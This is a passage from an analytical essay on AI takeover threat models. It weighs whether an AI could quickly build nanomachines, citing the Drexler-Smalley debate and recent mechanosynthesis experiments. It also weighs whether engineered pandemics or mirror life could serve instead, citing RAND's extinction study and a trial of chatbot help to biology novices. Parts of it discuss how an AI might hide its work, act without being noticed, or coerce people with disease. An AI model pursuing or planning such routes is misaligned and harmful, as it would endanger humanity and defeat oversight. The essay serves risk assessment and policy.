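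For takeover without warning, the priorities change much more. In the independent version of the example, monitoring that halved the chance of an unannounced takeover through nanotechnology would reduce the total chance from 35 to 21 per cent. If nanotechnology were impossible, the total would be 7 per cent and watching for nanotechnology would achieve nothing. Watching for robot factories, chip plants and unusual purchases of equipment would then make more sense.

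A change in probability affects a decision only if it crosses the point at which you would act differently. Someone who supports limits on AI development whenever the chance of takeover is above 10 per cent will support them at both 79 and 70 per cent. But if the same person wants emergency powers to shut down data centres only when the chance of a takeover without warning is at least 10 per cent, ruling out nanotechnology would change their mind, because that chance would fall from 35 to 7 per cent. More disruptive policies also need a larger or more certain reduction in risk to justify them. Checking DNA orders is a nuisance for a few companies, whereas limits on AI development could delay medicines and much else that people want.

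## Whether an AI could build nanomachines, and how fast

An AI could use nanomachines for a surprise attack only if such machines are possible and it could develop them with few experiments. People who accept the first condition often reject the second. For example, one of the sharpest critics of the idea that an AI could quickly invent nanomachines runs a company trying to build them.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

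Smalley objected to Drexler's assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001, citing two problems he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He reasoned that a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, that these wouldn't all fit because they would be made of atoms too, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men continued the argument.

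Drexler replied that he had never proposed any fingers, because mechanosynthesis positions whole molecules. Each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also build molecules without fingers.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but they do it in water. A machine that relied on them couldn't make anything that water would spoil, and no living thing has ever made a silicon crystal or steel. To work without water, Drexler's machines would need a kind of chemistry that, in Smalley's words, had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would keep molecules apart until they were needed, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen ingredients, he expected each step to be as reliable as a switching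 operation in a computer.

In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had written that when a reaction went wrong, a designer could try other conditions or choose another product. Smalley expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

Neither man could point to an experiment that settled this, because nobody had yet built anything out of carbon in this way. Chemists have since begun to test their predictions.

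### Objections from the chemistry of living cells

In 2023 a LessWrong writer with a strong interest in biochemistry made a more detailed case against self-replicating nanomachines that outperform living cells. The post lists more than a dozen problems, four of which seem especially hard to solve.

A nanomachine's loose parts would stick together without a liquid to separate them, because attraction between surfaces is proportionally much stronger at this scale. Water is by far the best liquid because it dissolves ions and helps proteins keep their shape. A vacuum would be worse than dry air because the machine would have to take in raw materials without letting gas leak in, and the writer expects that pumping the gas out again would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary microbes.

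Precise chemistry also seems to need flexible tools. An enzyme changes shape to grip its ingredients and to drive a difficult reaction with the energy of an easy one. But a molecule that can change shape is held together partly by weak forces, so it shakes violently at room temperature, and a rigid arm with such a tool on the end couldn't place anything accurately. Without the flexible tool, the arm couldn't detect whether the reaction had happened. A machine with enzymes would need ribosomes to make them, so it would be a living cell, and the arms would be unnecessary.

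The ingredients needed to build diamond at room temperature are reactive enough to destroy any nearby enzyme, so the work requires a high vacuum. Once the carbon atoms are in place, nothing can remove them at low temperatures. The writer asks how a machine inside a diamond shell could reproduce.

Metals are no easier, because they react with air and water. A machine that added aluminium atoms to a surface one at a time would produce aluminium oxide all the way through. A replicator made largely of metal would also run short of raw material, since even algae and bacteria often can't find enough iron to keep growing.

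Commenters replied that several of these problems arise only if the designer keeps the rest of the cell's machinery. For example, a machine doesn't need energy-carrying molecules if it runs on electricity or mechanical power, which can easily cross the wall of a vacuum chamber. Another commenter asked what was wrong with the diamond-building tools that chemists had simulated, which look nothing like enzymes. The writer answered that they need a high vacuum. Another commenter suggested using bacteria, some of which can double in 20 minutes, for growth, and dry machines to make things that biology can't, such as very good computers.

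The replies work better for a desktop nanofactory than for "diamondoid bacteria". The factory could sit inside a vacuum chamber with a pump and a power cable, whereas the bacteria would have to fit everything into a body the size of a cell. But a factory that needs a vacuum chamber can't copy itself until it can also make chambers and pumps. It would probably spread more slowly than the machines in Yudkowsky's story and be easier to find.

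### The attempt to build with diamond

Freitas, who designed the artificial blood cell, and Ralph Merkle were the main members of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and tried to turn Drexler's proposal into a working device. Their paper *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* described the operation they wanted to achieve first. A tool would hold a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, press it against a chosen spot on a diamond surface, and leave it there.

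titotal's 2023 investigation explains why letting go is the difficult part. In one of the collaboration's studies, the tool was a cluster of diamond-like cages with two germanium atoms gripping the dimer. The simulated dimer bonded to the diamond readily, because doing so released about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away then took about 5 electronvolts, which is roughly 200 times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. A machine can supply that much by pulling. But the dimer was now attached at both ends, and it took less energy to tear it off the diamond than to tear it off the tool. When the chemists simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the dimer behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

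The study also found that two tools that touched would fuse together or pull hydrogen off each other, so a factory would have to keep them apart. The patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* covers the same research and adds that a misplaced dimer can form a stable defect, which limits how far off target the tool can be.

A later study simulated a very similar operation and got a much more favourable result, so the two studies' results conflict on whether the tool works. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* reports that the researchers used more than 100,000 hours of processor time and that the germanium tool placed the dimer successfully at both room temperature and the temperature of liquid nitrogen. *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* describes the method, which recalculates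 the behaviour of the electrons at each step as the atoms move. titotal found it strange that the dimer always ended up in the higher-energy state. A commenter suggested that this state may be the preferred one once the atoms' vibrations are included.

Philip Moriarty led the collaboration's only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham. He had published a sceptical critique of Drexler's ideas in 2004 but thought the research worth doing. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. As far as he knew, only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody can tell whether a dimer has landed. The team switched to silicon, where it used a probe to flip atoms back and forth. This was a mechanical operation on single atoms, but it didn't add anything to the surface.

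The collaboration had planned to be assembling complex structures and running many assembly tools in parallel by 2023, and selling nanofactories by 2030. It never got as much funding as it wanted, and titotal could find hardly any published work on the subject after 2013. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived, assuming AI does not dramatically speed up the work.

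However, titotal was wrong to think the project had ended; it had only stopped publishing papers. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* includes the career history of a chemist who joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two leading advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a scientist who works there, announces the company's first experimental preprint and explains that the company had been filing patents instead of submitting journal articles.

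### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

CBN's method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a fine metal tip across a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Chemists can use the tip to push atoms around, but they rarely know how the atoms at its end are arranged, so they can't control what reacts with what. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) stood tall molecules on a piece of silicon and lowered a second, flat-topped piece over them. Each molecule acts as a microscope tip that produces an image of the flat top and can also serve as a tool for altering it.

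The tool molecule is a cage on three legs, topped by two carbon atoms and an iodine atom. Removing the iodine exposes a very reactive carbon. The operator lines that carbon up with a hydrogen atom on the silicon above, switches off the voltage and moves the two together. At a distance, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach the tool. The barrier shrinks and then disappears as the gap closes, so the hydrogen jumps across even at extremely low temperatures.

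The same tool can deposit its two carbon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed it against bare silicon, but it left the carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first covered the silicon with hydrogen and then removed two hydrogen atoms. This left the carbon only one convenient place to attach, which made the operation much more reliable. They placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X, and in other experiments attached one pair to another to make a four-atom chain.

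| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one of the two pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
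| Lengthen the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

In 2023 titotal wrote that placing a single dimer on a surface had proved too hard. CBN's chemists have since done it hundreds of times, though on silicon rather than diamond.

CBN's tools work in a vacuum, so Smalley was wrong in 2003 to think that precise reactions of this kind require an enzyme-like tool and a liquid. He was nearly right that pushing molecules together on bare silicon produces the wrong reaction, but Cowie and her colleagues solved that problem by changing the conditions, as Drexler had recommended. There are now some reliable reactions of this kind, but still very few.

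It is much too early to conclude that a nanofactory would work. Making two neighbouring chains, which contain eight carbon atoms in total, takes four steps, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing both chains without a mistake. Even if every step succeeded 97 per cent of the time, 100 steps in a row would all succeed only about once in 20 attempts. Blue and colleagues corrected one kind of error by picking up a stray silicon atom, so a mistake doesn't always ruin the work. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 50 trillion trillion atoms, and Drexler's factory would have to place them with very few errors.

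The experiments took place at 4 kelvin, though some of the silicon removals also worked at 77 kelvin. The operators advance the tool in tiny steps and take a new image after each one, which is far slower than the million operations a second that Drexler projected. They also have to move to a fresh tool molecule for each carbon pair. A factory would have to reload its tools and eventually make them itself, whereas CBN's chemists make theirs by ordinary chemistry.

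Everyone who wrote the three papers works or has worked for CBN, which has applied for patents and keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the papers, points out that Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three. The results would be more convincing if an unconnected laboratory repeated them. The chemists give several reasons for their interpretation, including the changes in each tool's images after a reaction and the close match between the images and simulations.

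### Whether thinking could replace experiments

Even if nanofactories are possible, the AI in Yudkowsky's story would still have to design the first one almost entirely by thought. In another LessWrong discussion, the founder of a nanotechnology company called this impossible. The founder expects the work to take years of experiments and thinks no amount of simulation would shorten it much.

The equations of quantum mechanics describe how atoms react, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, calculates how densely electrons are spread through a molecule instead of following each one. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as much computing.

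The founder objects that this method ignores van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules that would dominate how nanomachines work. That is true of the simplest versions, but CBN's chemists used one that corrects for these forces. The founder's other examples are harder to dismiss. Atoms on the surfaces of silicon and gold rearrange themselves in ways that the cheaper methods don't predict, and anyone building on such a surface has to know where its atoms are. The founder also says that when Merkle and Freitas got money for laboratory work, they found that many of their simulated reactions went differently in practice. The reactions come from *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, which proposes nine tools for building diamond, but the founder doesn't say which reactions failed.

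CBN's results suggest that simulation predicts reactions well when the energy difference between two outcomes is large, and poorly when it is small. Whether the original tool leaves its carbon behind depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Blue and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to predict which would break. If anything, the figures favour the tool keeping its carbon, yet on the prepared surface it nearly always gave the carbon up. The chemists then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which they calculated would strengthen its grip by about 0.3 electronvolts. They expected the new tool to pull out silicon atoms more often, and it did so every time. A designer who relied on calculation could perhaps succeed by choosing only reactions with a large energy difference, but would need to know how large is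 safe.

The founder's opponent thought that a superintelligence would have many other ways to make progress. It might find patterns in existing data that people had missed, prove mathematical shortcuts, invent better simulation methods, or look for a small class of structures that are easy to predict. If it couldn't decide between several theories, it could make a plan for each. The founder answered that AI has done best with enormous amounts of data, and that very little data exists about nanomachines. Published experiments also contain mistakes and occasional fraud. An AI that can't do its own experiments might invent many models that fit most of the literature, with no way to tell which was right.

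Another participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories. They have a billion years to think and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for simulations, but can do essentially no interesting experiments. The participant gave them about a 40 per cent chance of working out how to build nanomachines, and argued that a superintelligence might be even more capable.

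The founder gave them no chance, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. A billion years of thought doesn't help if the answer isn't in the information you have. The participant replied that if the same team had only the books of 1900 and plenty of film of the world at that time, it could probably reinvent aeroplanes, rockets and most other modern technology without a single test. The founder objected that these inventions are a biased sample, because we already know they work. Nobody knows whether there is any way to get from today's tools to a nanofactory.

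The fingers comparison assumes what the founder needs to prove, because the laws of physics are known well enough to say a good deal about molecules that nobody has made. But the 40 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because the team would do 10 trillion years of thinking between them. On Karnofsky's assumptions, 10³⁰ operations would be enough for about 300 million years of human-level thought, around 30,000 times less. A superintelligence might make better use of each year, but someone who gives the immortal team 40 per cent could reasonably give the first superintelligence much less.

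A limit of 10³⁰ operations would also restrict how large a system an AI could simulate. If the processors in the 2006 diamond study each did five billion operations a second, the whole study took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The limit would allow about 500 billion studies of that size, enough to examine a vast number of separate reactions. But a single simulation of the same length that used all 10³⁰ operations would cover only about 1.6 million atoms, or a cube of diamond about 20 nanometres wide. An AI would therefore have to work out the behaviour of a factory from the behaviour of its parts, as human engineers do with ordinary machines. Small errors in the method would remain however often it ran the calculation.

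A critic and a defender had a similar argument about the DNA order that begins Yudkowsky's story. The critic compared new molecular machines to high-energy physics, where no amount of studying ordinary data can replace a particle accelerator. The defender answered that someone in the 1500s might have been just as sure that people would never learn what the sun is made of, since they couldn't go there to take samples. The defender added that engineers don't have to predict everything, since a tap works even though the water in the pipe swirls unpredictably. The critic agreed, but thought that finding designs as dependable as a pipe takes many experiments, as it did for transistors. Offered an even bet on whether a superintelligence could design nanobots without first running its own experiments, the defender preferred not to bet, but would have chosen yes if forced.

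In the discussion *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, another defender conceded that the problem is extremely hard and that humans won't solve it soon, but warned that sceptics in 1600 would have used similar reasoning to rule out cars. That is a good reason not to call nanofactories impossible, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could build one, and cars didn't appear until nearly three centuries after 1600.

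### How long the experiments would take

Most people in these debates accept that an AI would need to run some experiments, so in practice they mainly disagree about how many it would need and how long each would take. One commenter thinks Yudkowsky starts from Drexler's hope that human scientists could build nanomachines within a lifetime, then assumes that a superintelligence would do the research thousands of times faster, cutting 30 years to a few days. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise suggests that superintelligences running on existing computers could think at least 10,000 times as fast as people.

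Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. Suppose titotal's figure of 60 years is right, and a tenth of that time would be spent waiting for equipment, samples and results. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as people would finish the other 54 years' work in about two days, but would still have to wait six years. To finish in a few weeks, it would also have to avoid nearly all the experiments that people would have done. It might avoid many of them, since a better scientist wastes fewer experiments. titotal says that a large part of practical research is finding out what went wrong with the last experiment, such as a careless colleague contaminating the samples.

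Simulation time is less of an obstacle. titotal notes that good simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, but a commenter replies that a patient AI could easily wait that long if nobody noticed it.

The speed would depend mostly on how many experiments have to happen one after another. An AI with enough equipment could do 1,000 independent tests as quickly as one. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, 100 tests would take nearly seven months at two days each, and almost six years at three weeks each. The defender of the DNA story thought an AI could shorten such a series by designing the first molecules to test several possibilities without waiting for new instructions, but this would help only with outcomes the AI had foreseen.

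Proteins are the best candidate for quick tests. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories promised to deliver made-to-order molecules within 72 hours. The defender also quoted a talk about a "digital-to-biological converter", a machine that receives a DNA sequence by email and makes the DNA, a protein or even a virus with no human help. Its makers say it takes one or two days to do work that used to take weeks or months. But making a protein quickly doesn't reveal what it does, and the critic in that discussion thought AlphaFold doesn't either. The parts of a new kind of machine might also be much harder to predict than amino acids, which are standard parts with fairly predictable behaviour.

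It is also unclear whether proteins lead to the machines that Yudkowsky describes. Drexler suggested in 2003 that chemists could begin with molecular machines that work in liquid and use them to gain more and more control. titotal doubts that this would solve the problems in the later stages. Two diamond-building tools would still stick together if they touched, and a soft, wobbling protein would probably hold a tool less steadily than the computer-controlled equipment that laboratories already have.

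AI has reduced the computing needed for some of the calculations. The nanotechnology founder, who is skeptical of the one-shot theory, praised a program that had learned to predict the forces between atoms from simulations of crystals. It also worked well for liquids and gases, which it hadn't been trained on. This is some evidence that AI can apply chemical knowledge in unfamiliar conditions. The founder replied that the program's makers could check its predictions against plenty of data, and that such data doesn't exist for nanomachines.

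AI seems to have contributed little to the recent mechanosynthesis experiments. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to classify their microscope images, and they used a chatbot to simulate referee comments on their paper. Their progress came mainly from better tools and better-prepared surfaces, after the company had many years of patient funding. An AI that took over such a laboratory would start from a better position than titotal imagined in 2023, but the machine it took over would be one that has so far placed only dozens of carbon atoms.

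### Evidence that would change people's minds

If another laboratory repeated CBN's results, that would be evidence that nanofactories are possible. Building a stiff three-dimensional structure from hundreds of atoms would be stronger evidence. Building one on diamond would resolve the main difficulty Moriarty raised, and doing so at room temperature would partly answer the objection that molecular tools shake too much. The most important step would be a tool that an automatic machine could reload and use thousands of times, because a factory can't depend on chemists to supply a new molecule for every operation.

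Believers should lose confidence if success rates stop improving, or if larger structures keep rearranging themselves. Blue and colleagues have already seen some rearrangement. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously formed a new pair across the gap. The result was stable and they could explain it, but a builder needs to predict such changes.

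Progress in the laboratory wouldn't settle whether an AI could build nanomachines without doing experiments. The kind of estimate that Epoch AI wants would help, because if a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build a nanofactory within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

A more direct test is to have AI systems predict the results of mechanosynthesis experiments without having seen them. CBN's unpublished records would suit this test because no AI could have learned the results from the internet, and the company says it will consider reasonable requests for data from academics. Given the design of a tool and a surface, an AI could estimate how often each outcome occurs. Chemists could start with easy cases, such as the redesigned silicon tool, and move on to close ones, such as the original tool on bare silicon.

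If AI systems got the close cases right for reactions unlike any in the published literature, the founder's claim that the answers aren't in the existing data would be hard to maintain. If they kept failing at those cases while improving at the rest of chemistry, Yudkowsky's defenders would have less reason to expect a nanofactory within weeks. It would also matter how many reactions in a row the systems could predict correctly, because predicting one saves only a single experiment and the AI in Yudkowsky's story has to predict thousands.

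## Whether biotechnology could take nanotechnology's place

Takeover stories without nanomachines usually use engineered disease instead, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in their 2025 book. Germs already exist, and they copy themselves and spread without factories. But the nanomachines in "AGI Ruin" not only kill people but also reach everyone on Earth before anyone can react, and they give the AI its own means of manufacture. How much of this a disease would have to do depends on whether the AI needs mass death, the collapse of organised resistance or human extinction.

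### Three outcomes of an engineered pandemic

Mass death would be the easiest of these to cause, but by itself it would gain an AI very little. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would still leave most soldiers, engineers and officials alive, and they would have good reason to look for whoever was responsible. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that past plagues were catastrophic but human societies carried on.

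Organised resistance collapses when people can no longer act together against the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity, sending troops to a data centre or running a rival AI. No particular death toll guarantees this, because it also depends on who dies, how many survivors are too ill or frightened to work, and whether anyone realises that an AI caused the outbreak. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes a spectrum from catastrophe to extinction. He finds little comfort in a disease that kills "only" half of humanity, because war and failing infrastructure could then kill many of the survivors.

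Causing extinction is far harder. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, explains that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to defeat people's attempts to understand and respond to the threat. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 2.7 million.

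Many of the survivors would be people the disease never reached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease infects 99 per cent of humanity and kills 99.9 per cent of the people it infects. About 8 million people would recover, but another 80 million would never catch it, and they would survive even if the disease were always fatal. Some might live on remote islands or in villages with few visitors, and other communities would cut themselves off once they heard about the disease.

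People also react differently to the same germ depending on their age, genes and past infections. If a disease reached everyone and one person in 10,000 could survive it, about 800,000 people would again be left. The survivors would also fight the disease with quarantines and perhaps new medicines. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on a RAND exercise about an AI-enabled pandemic, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose that governments prepare with better biological surveillance, early-warning systems and more intelligence work. An early warning would help isolated communities most, since they have to close themselves off before the first infected visitor arrives.

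Nielsen considers this kind of response the best answer to his own worries. People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and they would have AI to help with this one. He expects that approach to work well in the short term. But AI might improve too suddenly for institutions to keep up, and defending against a simple weapon can be much harder than using it.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

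In May 2025 RAND published "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a study by Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

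The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change because people commonly see them as threats to human existence. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology as part of the most extreme predictions about AI, but the team didn't analyse it. The study therefore tests what an AI could do without nanotechnology.

Vermeer's team concluded that people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because humanity is too spread out and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But the team found that a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a potential falsification of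 our hypothesis", though they couldn't say how an AI would help bring it about.

The finding about disease is less definite. Vermeer's article calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat" and says that engineered disease could probably be made almost 100 per cent lethal and spread quickly around the world. He sees communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction. The study itself is more guarded and doesn't show that a disease could kill everyone. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the researchers write that they couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

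The nuclear finding is also more secure than the one about disease. The three RAND researchers could count the warheads, and that number limits the damage however clever the attacker is, unless somebody builds many more. The danger from disease depends on what biology allows and how much of it the attacker understands, and a superintelligence might understand far more than the researchers did.

Vermeer and his colleagues thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

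- the goal of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is especially difficult for an AI that uses disease. It would have to find and kill the isolated survivors after the pandemic, but the researchers expected that the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would therefore have to kill the survivors while its power supply was failing, or replace its human workers before the pandemic.

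The three routes could also work together. The disease wouldn't need to be as lethal if the AI attacked the survivors with other weapons, and a small remaining population might not survive the next natural disaster. This makes extinction more plausible than it would be by any single route, but the AI would have to control more physical systems, and do so after society has begun to collapse.

### Takeover without extinction

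A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study had set too high a standard, because a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

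The Dutch example shows that a country can lose its independence with few deaths, but it is less useful for judging an AI whose main weapon is disease. Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the cities and enforce its orders after the surrender, which a germ cannot do. An AI might threaten to release a disease, or offer the cure to people who obeyed, but the people it threatened could still switch off its computers unless it had already hidden or protected them. It would also need human allies or robots to govern the survivors.

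The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. A commenter replied that the natural first step would be to name a fourth. RAND can't show that it has considered every method a superintelligence might think of. But as with Yudkowsky's examples, nobody can check a method that its defenders don't describe.

How much the RAND study matters depends partly on the definition of existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using the term mainly for extinction, because most discussion of AI risk is about extinction. Under that definition, RAND asked the right question. Someone who fears a permanent loss of control has much less reason to be reassured, since an AI could leave millions of people alive and still rule them forever.

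Disease could take nanotechnology's place in the argument without causing extinction, but it would have to stop people from resisting while the AI's computers keep running. These requirements conflict because armies and data centres both depend on electricity, transport, spare parts and people who come to work. An outbreak bad enough to stop a government from functioning would probably also leave the AI short of engineers.

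### Mirror life

Some biologists worry about mirror bacteria, which would depart more radically from nature than an engineered disease would. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Think Global Health's *Mirror life*, an article by some of the scientists who raised the alarm, explains that all known organisms use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though a few scientists had hoped to, out of curiosity and because mirror cells could make useful medicines.

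*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December, warned against creating mirror organisms. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries and included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. They published a 300-page technical report with the paper. One concern, as Nielsen describes it, is that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created".

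This warning matters to the argument about nanotechnology because it came from biologists who had no theory about AI to defend. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. They independently concluded that a tiny, self-copying organism unlike anything in nature could endanger most life on Earth. Drexler feared something similar in 1986, though the biologists' version doesn't require diamond or mechanical arms.

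But mirror life, like nanotechnology, doesn't exist yet, which weakens it as a weapon for an early AI. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genetics research centre whose founder was one of the authors, puts it at least a decade away. Other estimates in *The story of mirror life* range from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be hard. "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" says Jack Szostak, another of the authors. An AI might shorten the work, but how much would depend on how many experiments it could replace by thinking. Mirror life is therefore hard to count as a conventional route.

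Releasing an organism that damaged crops and animals would also be a crude way to take over the world, because it could starve the workers an AI depended on and might be impossible to stop. It would be more useful to an AI that wants everyone dead and no longer needs them than to one still trying to gain control.

The scientists want to stop work on creating mirror life before anyone gets close. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* supports a halt on such attempts until the risks are better understood, but recommends that research on individual mirror molecules continue, because it doesn't directly lead to a living cell. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced that several of the authors would help organise meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the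 findings and discuss prevention. The recommended halt isn't binding, and a misaligned AI wouldn't respect it in any case. But if human scientists stop, such an AI will have fewer published results to build on, and its own experiments will be easier to recognise as suspicious.

### How much AI helps people in the laboratory

Researchers can measure how much today's AI helps people with biology, though not what a superintelligence would do with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind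 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, but even this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group.

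After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The tasks proved so hard that the trial was too small to give a narrower range. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

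The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when a task required them to work with genetic sequences, and a beginner couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description. People who used the chatbots more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

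Brent and McKelvey (2025) draw a more alarming conclusion from what AI models know. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that existing models can already guide "motivated users" towards such weapons. The two findings can both be right, because someone could get good guidance from a model and still fail in the laboratory. But Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do, so their result is the better evidence about beginners. As a measure of the technology, however, it is out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. Participants in their trial also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

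AI companies' own assessments also cover more skilled users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between novel weapons and existing ones is useful because no known disease has come close to killing everyone. An AI that wanted to cause extinction would therefore need to invent something new.

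### From helping novices to acting alone

Swoboda and colleagues separate the danger that people will misuse AI from the danger that AI will pursue goals of its own. A trial with novices is mainly evidence about misuse. The chatbots' help had to pass through a beginner who might ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or spill the sample. A superintelligence could avoid much of this by hiring professionals, controlling an automated laboratory or using robots. It would also be far better at biology than the chatbots of 2025. The trial is therefore very weak evidence about how likely such a system is to succeed, and would have been even if AI had doubled the novices' success rate, which it apparently didn't.

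The trial is relevant to one detail of Yudkowsky's story, in which the AI gets an unwitting person to mix the proteins it has ordered. If about 95 per cent of beginners fail at a difficult procedure even with a chatbot's help, an untrained helper would probably fail too, unless the AI gave much better instructions or made the task much simpler. A trained technician would be more reliable, but also more likely to question the purpose of the work.

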